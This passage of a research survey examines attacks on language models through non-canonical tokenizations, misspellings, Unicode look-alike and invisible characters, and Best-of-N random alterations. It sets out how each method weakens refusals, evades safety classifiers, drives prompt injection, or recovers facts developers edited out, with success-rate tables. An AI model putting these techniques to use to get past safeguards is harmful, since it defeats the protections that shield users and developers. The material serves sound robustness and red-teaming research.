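A harmless example uses a question from *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026): which of the words "up", "baby", "rain" and "glad" has the most b's? The right answer is "baby". Suppose an attacker wants the model to answer "glad". Then x is the question and r is "glad".

In Llama 3's canonical tokenization, "baby" and "most" are single tokens. Suppose the model gives "glad" a probability of 0.02 with this tokenization. (The probabilities here are invented, but the splits are real.) The program lists the tokenization's neighbours, including one with [ba, by] in place of [baby] and another with [mos, t] in place of [most]. It runs the model on each and finds that [ba, by] raises the probability of "glad" to 0.05, more than any other single step. It keeps [ba, by] and lists the neighbours of the new tokenization.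 Now [mos, t] gives the largest gain, raising the probability to 0.11. The program repeats this for a fixed number of rounds, changing the tokenization but not the text of the question.

This search is greedy. It always takes the step that looks best at the moment, so it can miss the best tokenization if every route there first passes through worse ones. Geh and colleagues found that the search ended at lower probabilities when it started from the canonical tokenization than from a random one, so they used random starting points. To save time, they scored 128 randomly chosen neighbours in each round rather than all of them. Their results are therefore a lower bound on what a full search could achieve.

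Steger and colleagues adapt the method to multiple-choice questions. Instead of naming one wrong answer, they raise the margin between the most probable wrong answer and the right one:

margin(v) = max p(wrong answer | v) − p(right answer | v).

The model answers incorrectly once the margin is above zero. Their program stops early if no neighbour improves the margin. The version by Geh and colleagues, as written, moves to the best neighbour it has scored even if the current tokenization is better.

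### The worst case on a harmless task

Steger and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1b, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, on Language Game, a set of questions about the spelling and length of words. They used only canonical tokenizations in this training. The model then answered 94.0% of the test questions correctly in canonical form. With uniformly random tokenizations its accuracy fell by 29.8 points, to 64.2%. When the researchers searched for a harmful tokenization of each question, it fell to 6.1%. (Fine-tuning on random tokenizations raised this last figure to 69.6%.)

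For most of the questions that the model answered correctly under a typical random tokenization, a simple search found another tokenization that made it fail. In a separate test, a model with only 50 million parameters answered 62% of a version of the CUTE spelling questions correctly. The attack lowered its accuracy to 7% when starting from the canonical tokenization and to 2% from a random one.

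The model may not have understood the questions it got wrong, even though 6.1% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The search can push accuracy below chance because it looks specifically for cases in which a wrong option scores higher than the right one. The margin does not show whether the model misjudged the option letters or could not make sense of the question.

The task probably also makes the drop larger. The embedding of the token [baby] doesn't spell out its letters, so the model must learn which letters each token contains. Language Game draws its training words from the thousand most common in English, and most of these are single tokens in canonical form. Fine-tuning may teach the model to recall the letters of these whole-word tokens, which would help much less when it receives [ba, by]. Answering a question about the capital of France depends far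 less on knowing how tokens are spelled.

Another of Steger and colleagues' experiments supports this. They gave Llama-8b, a larger model that they had not fine-tuned, ten solved examples in canonical form and then a question under either a canonical or a random tokenization. Random tokenization lowered its score by 13.6 points on the Language Game spelling questions, but by between 1.9 and 7.4 points on six other benchmarks of science, common sense and everyday reasoning. The experiment tested only random tokenizations, and a search would presumably lower scores further on the other benchmarks too.

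Steger and colleagues also try to bound the effect mathematically. For a single-layer model, they derive that moving to a tokenization at distance k can change the output by at most a constant times √k. They treat this move as replacing k tokens in a sequence of fixed length, but splitting a token lengthens the sequence and shifts every later token by one place. The proof therefore covers steps such as [p, enguin] to [peng, uin], which keep the length the same, but not the many steps that split or merge tokens.

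### Requests that a model should refuse

An attack on refusals has to meet a stricter condition than an attack on quiz answers, because the model must stop refusing but still process the request well enough to give a useful answer.

Geh and colleagues first tested random tokenizations of a single harmful request, without any search. They sampled 16 tokenizations at each distance from the canonical one, had the models write 32 responses to each, and graded the responses with StrongREJECT. The canonical tokenization tended to have the lowest score. On Llama 3 the scores rose with distance and then fell, which fits a gradual loss of meaning, while on OLMo 2 they seemed to keep rising. Random sampling was enough to weaken the refusals, but one request is too few to show how general the effect is.

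They then ran the search on the same three small models as in their multiple-choice test, using three sets of harmful requests: AdvBench (520 requests), Malicious (100) and MasterKey (45). They used the opening words of a compliant answer as the target r, as GCG does. For comparison, they ran three attacks that change the text of the prompt. GCG adds its optimized suffix. AutoDAN develops text around the request with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates. FFA puts the request into fixed, misleading templates.

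The researchers also combined the methods by placing the tokenization that the search had found for each request inside the prompts from the other attacks. Each model wrote 32 responses to each request under each attack. The table gives the mean StrongREJECT scores for AdvBench, Malicious and MasterKey, in that order.

| Attack | Llama 3 (1B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | OLMo 2 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (canonical request) | 0.023 / 0.176 / 0.272 | 0.020 / 0.042 / 0.219 | 0.015 / 0.036 / 0.231 |
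| GCG | 0.073 / 0.311 / 0.258 | 0.170 / 0.385 / 0.291 | 0.044 / 0.070 / 0.211 |
| AutoDAN | 0.060 / 0.173 / 0.146 | 0.429 / 0.336 / 0.294 | 0.239 / 0.281 / 0.360 |
| FFA | 0.022 / 0.159 / 0.211 | 0.109 / 0.127 / 0.215 | 0.447 / 0.513 / 0.438 |
| Tokenization search | 0.275 / 0.517 / 0.451 | 0.150 / 0.104 / 0.290 | 0.214 / 0.238 / 0.370 |
| GCG + tokenization | 0.113 / 0.417 / 0.315 | 0.167 / 0.374 / 0.329 | 0.236 / 0.348 / 0.379 |
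| AutoDAN + tokenization | 0.099 / 0.235 / 0.169 | 0.390 / 0.406 / 0.352 | 0.670 / 0.697 / 0.612 |
| FFA + tokenization | 0.041 / 0.233 / 0.244 | 0.250 / 0.301 / 0.330 | 0.458 / 0.547 / 0.485 |

On Llama 3, the tokenization search scored highest on all three sets. On AdvBench it scored 0.275, nearly four times GCG's 0.073. On MasterKey it scored 0.451, compared with 0.272 for the plain request, while the three older attacks scored lower than the plain request.

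The search was less effective on the other two models. On Gemma 2, the search alone scored well below AutoDAN on AdvBench, about level with GCG and AutoDAN on MasterKey, and lowest of the four single attacks on Malicious. On OLMo 2, FFA scored higher than the search on every set, and more than twice as high on AdvBench and Malicious. The search was therefore the strongest single attack on only one of the three models. But it scored above the canonical request in all nine comparisons, so changing the tokenization weakened refusals in every model. The smallest gain, on Gemma 2 with Malicious, was from 0.042 to 0.104.

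Adding the tokenization to another attack raised the score in 24 of the 27 combinations, and the three exceptions were all on Gemma 2. The largest effect was on OLMo 2, where it raised AutoDAN's score on AdvBench from 0.239 to 0.670, and the combined attack had the highest scores in the table on all three sets. It makes sense that the effects can add up, since the two methods change different things.

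On Llama 3, however, every combination did worse than the tokenization search alone. Geh and colleagues suggest that Meta's safety training may have included known jailbreaks, so that recognizable parts of an attack prompt made the model more likely to refuse. Another possible reason is that the researchers optimized each tokenization for the bare request and then reused it inside a longer prompt, where it may not have been the best choice. A new search with the full prompt might have given higher scores.

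The search also ranked first on Llama 3 under a stricter measure. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The search succeeded in 23.7% of responses on AdvBench, 39.4% on Malicious and 27.2% on MasterKey, compared with 7.2%, 25.7% and 12.8% for GCG. On Gemma 2, it succeeded in only 1.4% of responses on Malicious. These percentages are averages over all responses, so an attacker who needs only one success in 32 attempts would succeed more often.

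The comparison has some weaknesses. GCG ran for 100 rounds, fewer than the *nanoGCG* default of 250, and may have done better with more. The tokenization search was also limited, as it scored only part of each neighbourhood. More importantly, the comparison had no control with random tokenizations. The search began at a random tokenization, and the trial with a single request suggests that this alone can weaken refusals. Without that control, one can't tell how much of the 0.275 on Llama 3 came from the search and how much from using an unusual tokenization at all.

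It is also unclear why Llama 3 was the most vulnerable. It was the smallest of the three, but the models also differ in their vocabularies and training data, including the data for refusals, and three models are too few to separate these explanations. All three are very small by current standards, so the scores are little evidence of how large the effect would be in a frontier model.

Geh and colleagues also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker adds an instruction to someone else's harmless request. They left the user's request in canonical form and searched only over tokenizations of the added instruction, which told the model to ignore everything else and print an offensive phrase. Across 440 combinations of request, instruction and phrase, all three models followed the instruction more often than when it was in canonical form. The tokenizations from the refusal experiments also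 caused two safety classifiers, which screen prompts for harmful content, to miss more of the requests.

### Facts that a developer has edited or removed

Besides adding refusals after a model's main training, developers may want to correct a single outdated fact or delete someone's personal details without retraining it. *The Tokens Remember*, from September 2026, examines whether such changes hold under other tokenizations.

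Suppose a developer wants a model to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome" instead of "Paris". Many editing methods first locate the layers where the model retrieves the fact about the subject, here the Eiffel Tower. They then change the weights in those layers so that the model's internal signal for the subject leads to the new answer. Some unlearning methods work similarly but suppress the old answer instead of replacing it. In both cases, the developer finds the signal by running the canonical tokenization and tries to leave everything else in the model unchanged.

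The study tested six such techniques on five open-weight models with 8 or 13 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo and Tulu families, using facts from six datasets. The researchers kept only facts that the original model completed correctly from the canonical prompt. After each edit, they gave the model 30 random non-canonical tokenizations of the prompt and always took the most probable next token. On average, 38.6% of these tokenizations brought back the old answer, and the rate ranged from 19.7% to 58.9% across combinations of model, technique and dataset.

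The average of 38.6% may overstate how thorough the edits were, because some tokenizations fail to produce the right answer even in an unedited model. One example is Llama 3 edited with MEMIT, a method that can change many facts at once. On questions about real authors, 70.1% of the non-canonical tokenizations gave the old answer before the edit and 43.8% did afterwards. The edit therefore removed the old answer in only about three eighths of the cases where it had appeared. Another 26.5% of the tokenizations gave neither the old nor the new answer after the edit.

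The researchers also built an attack called Toketive for someone who has the edited model but not the original, and who wants to find out whether a fact was changed and what the old answer was. The attack samples tokenizations and, about a third of the way through the layers, compares the model's internal state at the subject's last token with the state that the canonical tokenization produces. The edit tends to apply when the two states are very similar, and the model tends to lose the fact altogether when they are very different, so the attack concentrates on tokenizations in between. If few of these give the canonical answer, the attacker concludes that the fact was changed. The attacker then discards every completion that contains the new answer and takes the most common remaining answer as the old one.

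Toketive recovered the old answer as its first guess in 60.9% of cases and among its top five guesses in 74.5%, compared with 30.7% and 36.9% for random sampling. Choosing tokenizations by their effect on the model's internals therefore helps the attacker considerably, though even random sampling is often enough.

Small steps make T(x) searchable, but distance is a limited guide to what a tokenization does. On unedited models, the researchers tested how well the similarity of internal states and an ordinary edit distance between token sequences predict whether an alternative tokenization will give the right answer. Internal similarity ranked a tokenization that works above one that fails in 68% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 53% to 67% for edit distance and 50% for guessing. This edit distance also counts deletions, so it differs slightly from the measure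 that Geh and colleagues use. Nevertheless, the result suggests that two tokenizations at the same distance can have very different effects inside the model.

The simplest explanation for these results is that the edits change how the model gets from one tokenization of the subject to the answer, but leave much of the underlying knowledge in place. Another tokenization produces a somewhat different internal signal, which the altered weights may not redirect, so the model can still reach the old answer. The study doesn't establish this mechanism directly. It uses the similarity of internal states to choose promising tokenizations, and states explicitly that this similarity is not evidence for a theory of how models store facts.

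An attempt to repair the edits supports the idea that they are too narrow. The researchers applied MEMIT repeatedly, each time including tokenizations that had still produced the old answer. After four rounds, the share that got around the edit fell from 32% to 4%, but the unwanted effect on neighbouring facts grew to 8.6 times its original size. Ordinary fine-tuning also suppressed the old answer more reliably across tokenizations than the editing methods did, with side effects 5.2 times as large. A change that affects more of the model seems to cover more tokenizations, but also to alter things the developer wanted to keep. Since developers usually train refusals by fine-tuning, an alternative tokenization may not get around a refusal as often as it gets around one of these edits.

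## Misspellings, inserted spaces and other visible character edits

An attacker can type a misspelling by hand, without searching over tokenizations. The misspelling changes the original string x into a different string y, so the model receives enc(y), the canonical tokenization of y. Retokenization can't undo the edit, because decoding enc(y) gives y with the misspelling still in it.

### How one edit replaces several tokens

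The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. For example, "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo" are at distance 1 from "Hello", and "Haloo" is at distance 2 (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*).

A program can compute the distance by comparing the strings from the left. Write lev(a, b) for the distance and rest(a) for the string a without its first character. If one string is empty, the distance is the length of the other. If both start with the same character, the program drops it from each and continues. Otherwise

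lev(a, b) = 1 + min{ lev(rest(a), b), lev(a, rest(b)), lev(rest(a), rest(b)) },

where the three options are a deletion, an insertion and a replacement. Changing a capital letter costs 1, and swapping two neighbouring letters costs 2. The distance is the same in both directions, unlike tokenization distance, which ignores deletions.

The toy tokenizer from earlier, which learned the merges "ug", "un" and "hug", shows what a single edit can do to the tokens:

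| String | Edit | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| hugs | None | [hug, s] |
| bugs | Replace h with b | [b, ug, s] |
| huns | Replace g with n | [h, un, s] |
| hubs | Replace g with b | [h, u, b, s] |
| hu gs | Insert a space | [h, u] and [g, s] |

One wrong letter can prevent a whole chain of merges. If "hugs" is misspelled as "hubs", the tokenizer can't make the first merge, of "u" and "g" into "ug", so it can't build "hug" either.

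If someone types "t he" instead of "the", GPT-2's tokenizer outputs two tokens, "t" (ID 83) and " he" (ID 339), instead of one. The tokenizer attaches a space to the letters that follow it, so the second token differs from the "he" in the non-canonical tokenization [t, he]. Both versions split the word after the "t", but the model receives a different second vector in each case.

A misspelling or inserted space that looks minor to a human reader, because most of the letters stay where they were, can greatly change the model's input. Common words are often single tokens, and a typing error can replace that token's vector with several vectors that rarely occur together.

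A wrong letter usually changes the tokens of only one word, since BPE tokens don't cross whitespace. But an attacker who makes one edit in every word of a ten-word sentence can replace all of its tokens while leaving more than four fifths of its characters unchanged.

### From flipped letters to Charmer

Research on character edits is older than chat models. *HotFlip* (2017), by Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues, attacked a classifier that read text one character at a time. It used a gradient to estimate the effect of each possible letter change, much as GCG later did for tokens. According to *White-to-Black* (2019), one forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate which single change would raise the loss most. To combine several changes, the attack keeps the few most promising sequences at each step and extends them.

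The 2020 survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* notes that HotFlip can also insert and delete characters, and that its inventors extended it to whole words. HotFlip can't be applied directly to letters in a modern language model, because changing a letter can change the number of tokens, and a gradient for the old tokens doesn't account for that.

Belinkov and Bisk found in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017) that ordinary typing errors damage machine translation, even when they aren't chosen to do harm. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) confirmed the drop in quality and showed that adding artificial errors to the training data recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of it, but had no significant effect on a separate set of noisy text.

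Charmer, the attack that Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduced in 2024, looks for the worst edits and works on models of any kind. It treats the gaps between letters as places where an edit can happen, so a string of n characters has 2n + 1 places. "Penguin" has 15, and each can receive one of 26 letters or nothing, which makes 405 trial edits. (Some of them change nothing or give the same string twice, which leaves the 383 strings counted earlier.)

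This would take too many passes through the model when the sentence is long. Charmer therefore first puts a space in each position, measures how much the loss changes, and keeps the 20 most sensitive positions. It tries every character in those positions, keeps the best result, and repeats the process until the classifier misclassifies the sentence or the attack reaches its limit, usually ten edits.

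Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared a faster version of Charmer with attacks that replace whole words. They used Llama 2-Chat, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, as a classifier on three tasks:

| Task | Charmer: success (average edit distance) | Best word-substitution attack: success (average edit distance) |
|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 95.5% (2.6) | 85.8% (20.9) |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 93.5% (2.4) | 64.0% (18.0) |
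| Does one sentence follow from another? | 97.1% (1.7) | 90.8% (8.8) |

Charmer succeeded more often on every task and changed far fewer characters. The researchers claim a success rate above 95% on every benchmark, but the rate on the second task is just below that. These results concern wrong classifications, though, and a model that misjudges a film review after two typing errors won't necessarily answer a request it should refuse.

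Some earlier defences, which corrected or grouped misspelled words, had seemed to solve the problem in tests where the attacker had to leave the first and last letter of each word alone and use only lower-case English letters, among other restrictions. Against one of these defences, Charmer succeeded in 0.96% of cases under all the restrictions and in 98.09% when it could also use other characters.

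Character edits and word substitutions also seem to exploit different weaknesses. Training BERT, an older and smaller language model, on Charmer's edits reduced the success rate of single-character attacks from 64.0% to 20.3%, while the success rate of word substitutions stayed at 95.2%.

### Ten thousand random attempts

Attacks on refusals can work without this kind of search. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, alter the request at random by scrambling letters, changing capitals and replacing characters. A harmless question such as "How do penguins keep their eggs warm?" might become "HoW do pegnuins keEp thier eggs wram?", at edit distance 8. The attack sends the altered request to the model and has GPT-4o grade the response. If the attempt fails, the attack makes a new random alteration of the original request, and it continues until the first success or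 until it has made N attempts.

The researchers tested models from 2024 on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. With N = 10,000, GPT-4o gave at least one harmful response to 89% of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78% and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 50%. With N = 100, the rate was 50% for GPT-4o, at a cost of $9, and 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers sent each request once, unaltered, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful response to 0.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none.

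Some of this increase comes from repetition, because a model normally picks its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently. But across 500 attempts, altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as unaltered ones on the three models for which Hughes and colleagues report figures. When they repeated the full attack with the models' randomness set close to zero, the success rate fell by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and by 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

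When the researchers resent the successful prompts under the original settings, the prompts worked only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. They also found no clear pattern that separated successful alterations from unsuccessful ones. This suggests that many different misspellings each give the model a small chance of failing, and that the attacker mostly needs enough attempts.

### Why N changes the meaning of a success rate

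If an attempt at a given request succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01 for half the requests in a test and p = 0.0001 for the other half. The attack success rate is 0.5% with one attempt per request, 32% with 100 and 82% with 10,000, even though the probabilities for each attempt stay the same. A rate of 78% at N = 10,000 therefore can't be compared with a rate for a single attempt, or with an average over 32 responses like the one that Geh and colleagues report for their tokenization search.

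The differences between requests matter as much as the average. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, repeated the character-based attack on three open models from 2024, with 100 requests and 100 attempts at each:

| Model | Success per attempt | Success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.3% | 62% |

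If all requests had been equally likely to succeed, Gemma's 4.3% success rate per attempt would have risen to about 99% after 100 attempts. The actual rate was much lower because some requests succeeded often and others almost never.

Hughes and colleagues describe the growth with a power law,

−log(ASR) = a × N⁻ᵇ,

where ASR is the attack success rate and a and b are constants fitted to the data. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a curve through the rates at N = 100 and N = 10,000 has b ≈ 0.28, which means that a tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves −log(ASR). The researchers fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 points.

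Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain why such a law could arise. They assume that p varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution for values between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests for which all N attempts fail is then proportional to N⁻ᵅ. The exponent α is small when many requests have a p close to zero, so a group of very resistant requests slows the growth of the success rate. When most attacks succeed, this formula nearly matches the one from Hughes and colleagues.

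The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts, N. Feng and colleagues found that on GPT-4.1-mini (2025), random alterations did worse than another attack, ADV-LLM, with one attempt but better with 15.

Papers disagree on whether the growth follows a power law. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a theory in which the share of unsuccessful attacks falls as a power of N when an injected prompt has a weak effect, and exponentially when the effect is strong. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) finds that the exponent keeps rising with N in his data. He attributes the late exponential phase to the limited number of test requests. Once only the hardest request remains, the curve follows (1 − p)ᴺ for that request.

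Biroli's model used the first 100 attempts to predict results at 10,000, and its predictions were more accurate than those of a power law or the method from Feng and colleagues. But nearly all his experiments add random noise to the embeddings. He tested character edits only as a control, on one small model with 100 requests. His results are a good reason not to extrapolate the power law far beyond the data, but they don't refute the power law that Hughes and colleagues fitted to character-edit results for N up to 10,000.

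A large N also magnifies the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal in a thousand, 10,000 refusals will almost certainly include at least one apparent success. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked every flagged response by hand, although they also counted incomplete answers as successes if they contained relevant information. In a blind human check of responses from Qwen2.5-3B, Biroli found that only 14% of those flagged by his main automatic judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a second judge.

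### What is known about newer models

No Best-of-N results appear to have been published for the frontier models of 2026. The closest evidence is from Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with 7,826 harmful requests, each disguised in six fixed ways, including ciphers, split text and role-play. An attempt counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. By that standard, 80 of 46,956 attempts succeeded on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 succeeded on Fable 5 (0.04%).

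These models resist well-known disguises much better than the models of 2024 resisted repeated misspellings, but the two tests differ in nearly every respect. Franco didn't use random typing errors or try thousands of versions of each request. A success rate of 0.17% per attempt could still lead to a high overall rate after 10,000 attempts on each request, or the overall rate could stay low if nearly all the successes come from a few easy requests.

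### The 2025 study of special characters

Sarabamoun (2025), in *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models*, compared visible edits with other changes to characters. He tested seven open models with between 3.8 and 32 billion parameters, using ten base prompts and 15 kinds of alteration in four families. He reports more than 2,800 attempts in total. The averages below give each model equal weight:

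| Family | Examples | Average success | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicode control characters | Invisible characters, reversed text direction | 54.6% | 4% (GPT-OSS 20B) | 84% (DeepSeek-R1 7B) |
| Look-alike characters | Letters from other alphabets | 56.0% | 10% (GPT-OSS 20B) | 92% (Mistral 7B) |
| Structural changes | Reordered letters, words broken up by spaces | 64.9% | 32% (GPT-OSS 20B) | 86% (DeepSeek-R1 14B) |
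| Encodings | Base64, hexadecimal, simple ciphers | 66.0% | 28% (GPT-OSS 20B) | 94% (Phi-3 3.8B) |

Taken at face value, the results show that visible structural changes worked about as well as encodings and better than invisible or look-alike characters. GPT-OSS 20B was the most resistant model against every family of attack, but size alone explains little of the difference between models. Among the DeepSeek models, the 8B version averaged 40.0%, while the smaller 7B and the larger 14B both averaged about 78%.

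The study is weak evidence for any of these rates, mainly because it has no baseline with unaltered prompts. Mistral 7B's average was 85.5%, which could mean that the alterations weakened its refusals or that it would have answered most of the prompts anyway.

Sarabamoun judged replies mainly by keywords and other automatic rules, and checked borderline cases manually. Keyword rules can count a confused reply as a success, which makes the 94% success rate for encodings against Phi-3 suspicious. A model with 3.8 billion parameters may well have failed to decode many of the prompts and written something irrelevant.

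The numbers are also not fully consistent. All 28 success rates in the breakdown by model and family are even-numbered whole percentages, which would be natural with 50 attempts per rate, or 1,400 in total, but very unlikely with 100. Sarabamoun also gives 64.9% as the rate for reordered letters, the most successful structural change, and says that structural changes ranged from 45% to 65%. The average for the whole structural family can't also be 64.9%, as reported, if some of the changes did much worse.

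### When an edit changes the request

All these attacks rest on the assumption that the altered text keeps its meaning. Abad Rocamora and colleagues define a successful attack as any string within k edits of the original that changes the classifier's answer. But a single edit can turn "the film is now funny" into "the film is not funny". A classifier that changes its answer is then correct, yet under this definition the attack has succeeded. Keeping k small makes such cases less common but can't exclude them.

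Researchers often check whether an edited sentence keeps its meaning by using a second model to score its similarity to the original, but that model may also handle misspellings badly. In the film-review test on BERT, DeepWordBug, an older character-level attack, averaged 3.7 edits and a similarity score of 0.80. TextFooler, which substitutes words, averaged 17.2 edits and scored 0.82, though a person would probably recognize the original sentence more easily behind four typing errors than behind several new words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also cite a finding that 56.5% of the examples from one word-substitution attack changed the original meaning.

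The best way to check whether an edited jailbreak prompt still makes the same request is to look at the response. If "How do I feed a bear?" is misspelled as "How do I feed a bean?", an answer about bears shows that the model recovered the original question, while an answer about fertilizing a bean plant shows that the edit changed the request. A grader that compares the response with the original request can distinguish these cases, but one that only looks for refusals would count both as successes. Hughes and colleagues designed their alterations to keep the request recognizable, and their manual review of the responses provided a second check.

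By this standard, whether an edit preserves the meaning depends partly on the model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured accuracy on five benchmarks under 28 jailbreaks, which were not limited to character edits. Each model's accuracy dropped sharply once the model could no longer decode the altered text, and more capable models could decode more of the jailbreaks. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking lost almost no accuracy on four of the five benchmarks across nearly the whole range of jailbreaks. A heavily misspelled request may therefore fail against a weak model that can't decode it but work against a stronger one that can, unless the stronger model refuses it.

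## Invisible characters, look-alike letters and rare tokens

A person can see that a misspelled request has been altered, but some edits are invisible on screen. A tokenizer processes the numeric codes that represent characters, and different codes can display as the same text.

### One letter, two encodings

Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses for text, gives every character a number called its code point. Programmers write code points in hexadecimal after "U+", so the letter "é", number 233, is U+00E9. UTF-8, the usual encoding, stores each code point in one to four bytes. In a two-byte character such as "é", the first byte begins with the bits 110 and the second with 10, which leaves eleven bits for the code point. In eleven bits, 233 is 00011101001. The first five bits go in the first byte and the last six in the second, which gives 11000011 10101001, or C3 A9 in hexadecimal.

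Unicode also has a combining accent, U+0301, which software draws on top of the letter before it. An "e" followed by this accent has the UTF-8 bytes 65 CC 81 and looks the same as the single character "é", whose bytes are C3 A9. A byte-level BPE tokenizer usually has one token for the common pair C3 A9. It typically splits the version with the combining accent into a token for "e" and one or two more for the accent, unless a normalization step first converts both versions to the same form.

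Where no larger token fits, the tokenizer uses byte tokens. A vocabulary with all 256 of them can encode any text, though *TokEval* (2026), a test suite for tokenizers, notes that tokenizers often lack some. Decoding can still fail because a sequence of byte tokens need not be valid UTF-8, as *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* points out. For example, the byte C3 encodes a character only when a suitable second byte follows. V*, the set of all token sequences, therefore includes some that do not decode to valid text.

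### Same string, same appearance, same meaning

Whether an attack leaves the text unchanged depends on what one compares:

| Pair | Same string? | Same appearance? | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [p, enguin] and [peng, uin] | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "é" as one character and as two | No | Yes | Yes |
| "penguin" and "pengiun" | No | No | Yes |
| "account 1234", and "account 4321" with a control character that reverses the digits on screen | No | Yes | No |

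The account numbers come from *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021). A person sees 1234, but the digits are stored in the string as 4321, and an English-to-French translation system returned them in that order.

Invisible and look-alike edits change the string without changing how it looks, so they are character-level edits, as misspellings are. For example, changing the one-character "é" to the two-character version, "e" followed by a combining accent, takes one replacement and one insertion.

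### The attacks of 2021

Boucher and colleagues describe four classes of edit, which later studies have reused:

| Class | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | A character from another alphabet replaces one of the same shape | "penguin" with a Cyrillic letter in place of the "e" |
| Invisible characters | The string contains characters with no width | "penguin" with a zero-width space after "pen" |
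| Reordering | Control characters meant for mixing Hebrew or Arabic with English change the display order | The string holds "niugnep", but the screen shows "penguin" |
| Deletion | A backspace hides an extra character | "penx", a backspace, then "guin" |

Like an inserted space, a single look-alike letter can change most of a word's tokens. If a Cyrillic letter replaces the "e" in "penguin", Llama 3's tokenizer can't use the token "enguin". Deletion attacks are the hardest to deliver, because most systems don't copy deleted characters to the clipboard.

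*Fall of Giants* (2021) had already proposed an attack with zero-width characters two months earlier and identified 24 suitable ones. It also describes a 2018 phishing campaign that put such characters inside web addresses to get past Microsoft's filters.

Boucher and colleagues tested five open models and three commercial ones on five tasks, including translation and the detection of abusive language. They allowed up to five edits per text and chose them with a search that needed only the system's output. A single edit could make a vulnerable system perform much worse, and three edits broke most systems. In one example, a detector's toxicity score for an insult fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. Google Translate translated "paypal", spelled with one Cyrillic letter, as the Russian word for "father".

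Boucher and colleagues attribute much of this to how these systems handled unfamiliar characters. The systems replaced each piece of text they didn't recognize with a single "unknown" token, so the edit erased information. A chat model with a full set of byte tokens instead receives the actual bytes of a Cyrillic letter, and may have learned from Russian text how to interpret them. The 2021 results are therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect on current models.

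Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024) later applied the four classes to program code in *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*. They asked GPT models whether a piece of code matched its description, and the models did worse as more of the code was altered. However, they always counted "yes" as the correct answer, because they judged the code by how it looked on screen. A model that receives the code backwards, or with a stray letter and a backspace before every character, has some reason to answer "no".

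### An invisible suffix

Variation selectors are invisible characters that can change how the character before them looks. One of them turns a plain check mark into a coloured emoji. They have no visible effect after an ordinary letter, but they remain in the text when someone copies and pastes it.

Unicode has 256 variation selectors. In UTF-8, 16 of them take three bytes each and the other 240 take four. The selectors are rare in ordinary text, so BPE is unlikely to merge their bytes into larger tokens. Llama 2's tokenizer turns 240 of the 256 selectors (93.75%) into four tokens each, and GPT-4's does the same with 92.19%.

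These figures come from *Imperceptible Jailbreaking Against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports three tokens for most selectors in Llama 3.1, but the token IDs it lists appear to lack the first byte, so the true number is probably four.

The 240 longer selectors all start with the same two bytes, F3 A0, and differ only in the last two. An attacker who adds selectors to a prompt is therefore limited to fewer than 70 of the 32,000 rows in Llama 2's embedding table, and the same two tokens always fill about half of the added positions.

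In October 2025, Gao and colleagues showed that this is still enough to get around refusals. They added a long invisible suffix to each request and searched for a good one by making random changes and keeping those that raised the probability of a compliant opening. They tested four open models on 50 requests from AdvBench:

| Model | Unaltered request | Random selectors | Optimized selectors |
|---|---|---|---|
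| Vicuna 13B | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 28% | 100% |

An OpenAI model rated the responses, and only a rating of 10 out of 10 counted as a success. The attack could sample several responses to the same request, so the success rates are not single-attempt rates. Llama 3.1 generally needed the most attempts.

Gao and colleagues also list success rates from other papers for attacks with visible suffixes. GCG reached 54% on Llama 2 and 92% on Mistral, while two newer methods reached 100% on both. The set-ups varied, so small differences mean little, but using only invisible characters seems to have lowered the success rate surprisingly little on these models.

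People cannot see the suffix, but it adds thousands of tokens to a short question, so any program that counts tokens would detect it. The search for a suffix also needs the model's output probabilities, although the finished suffix is plain text.

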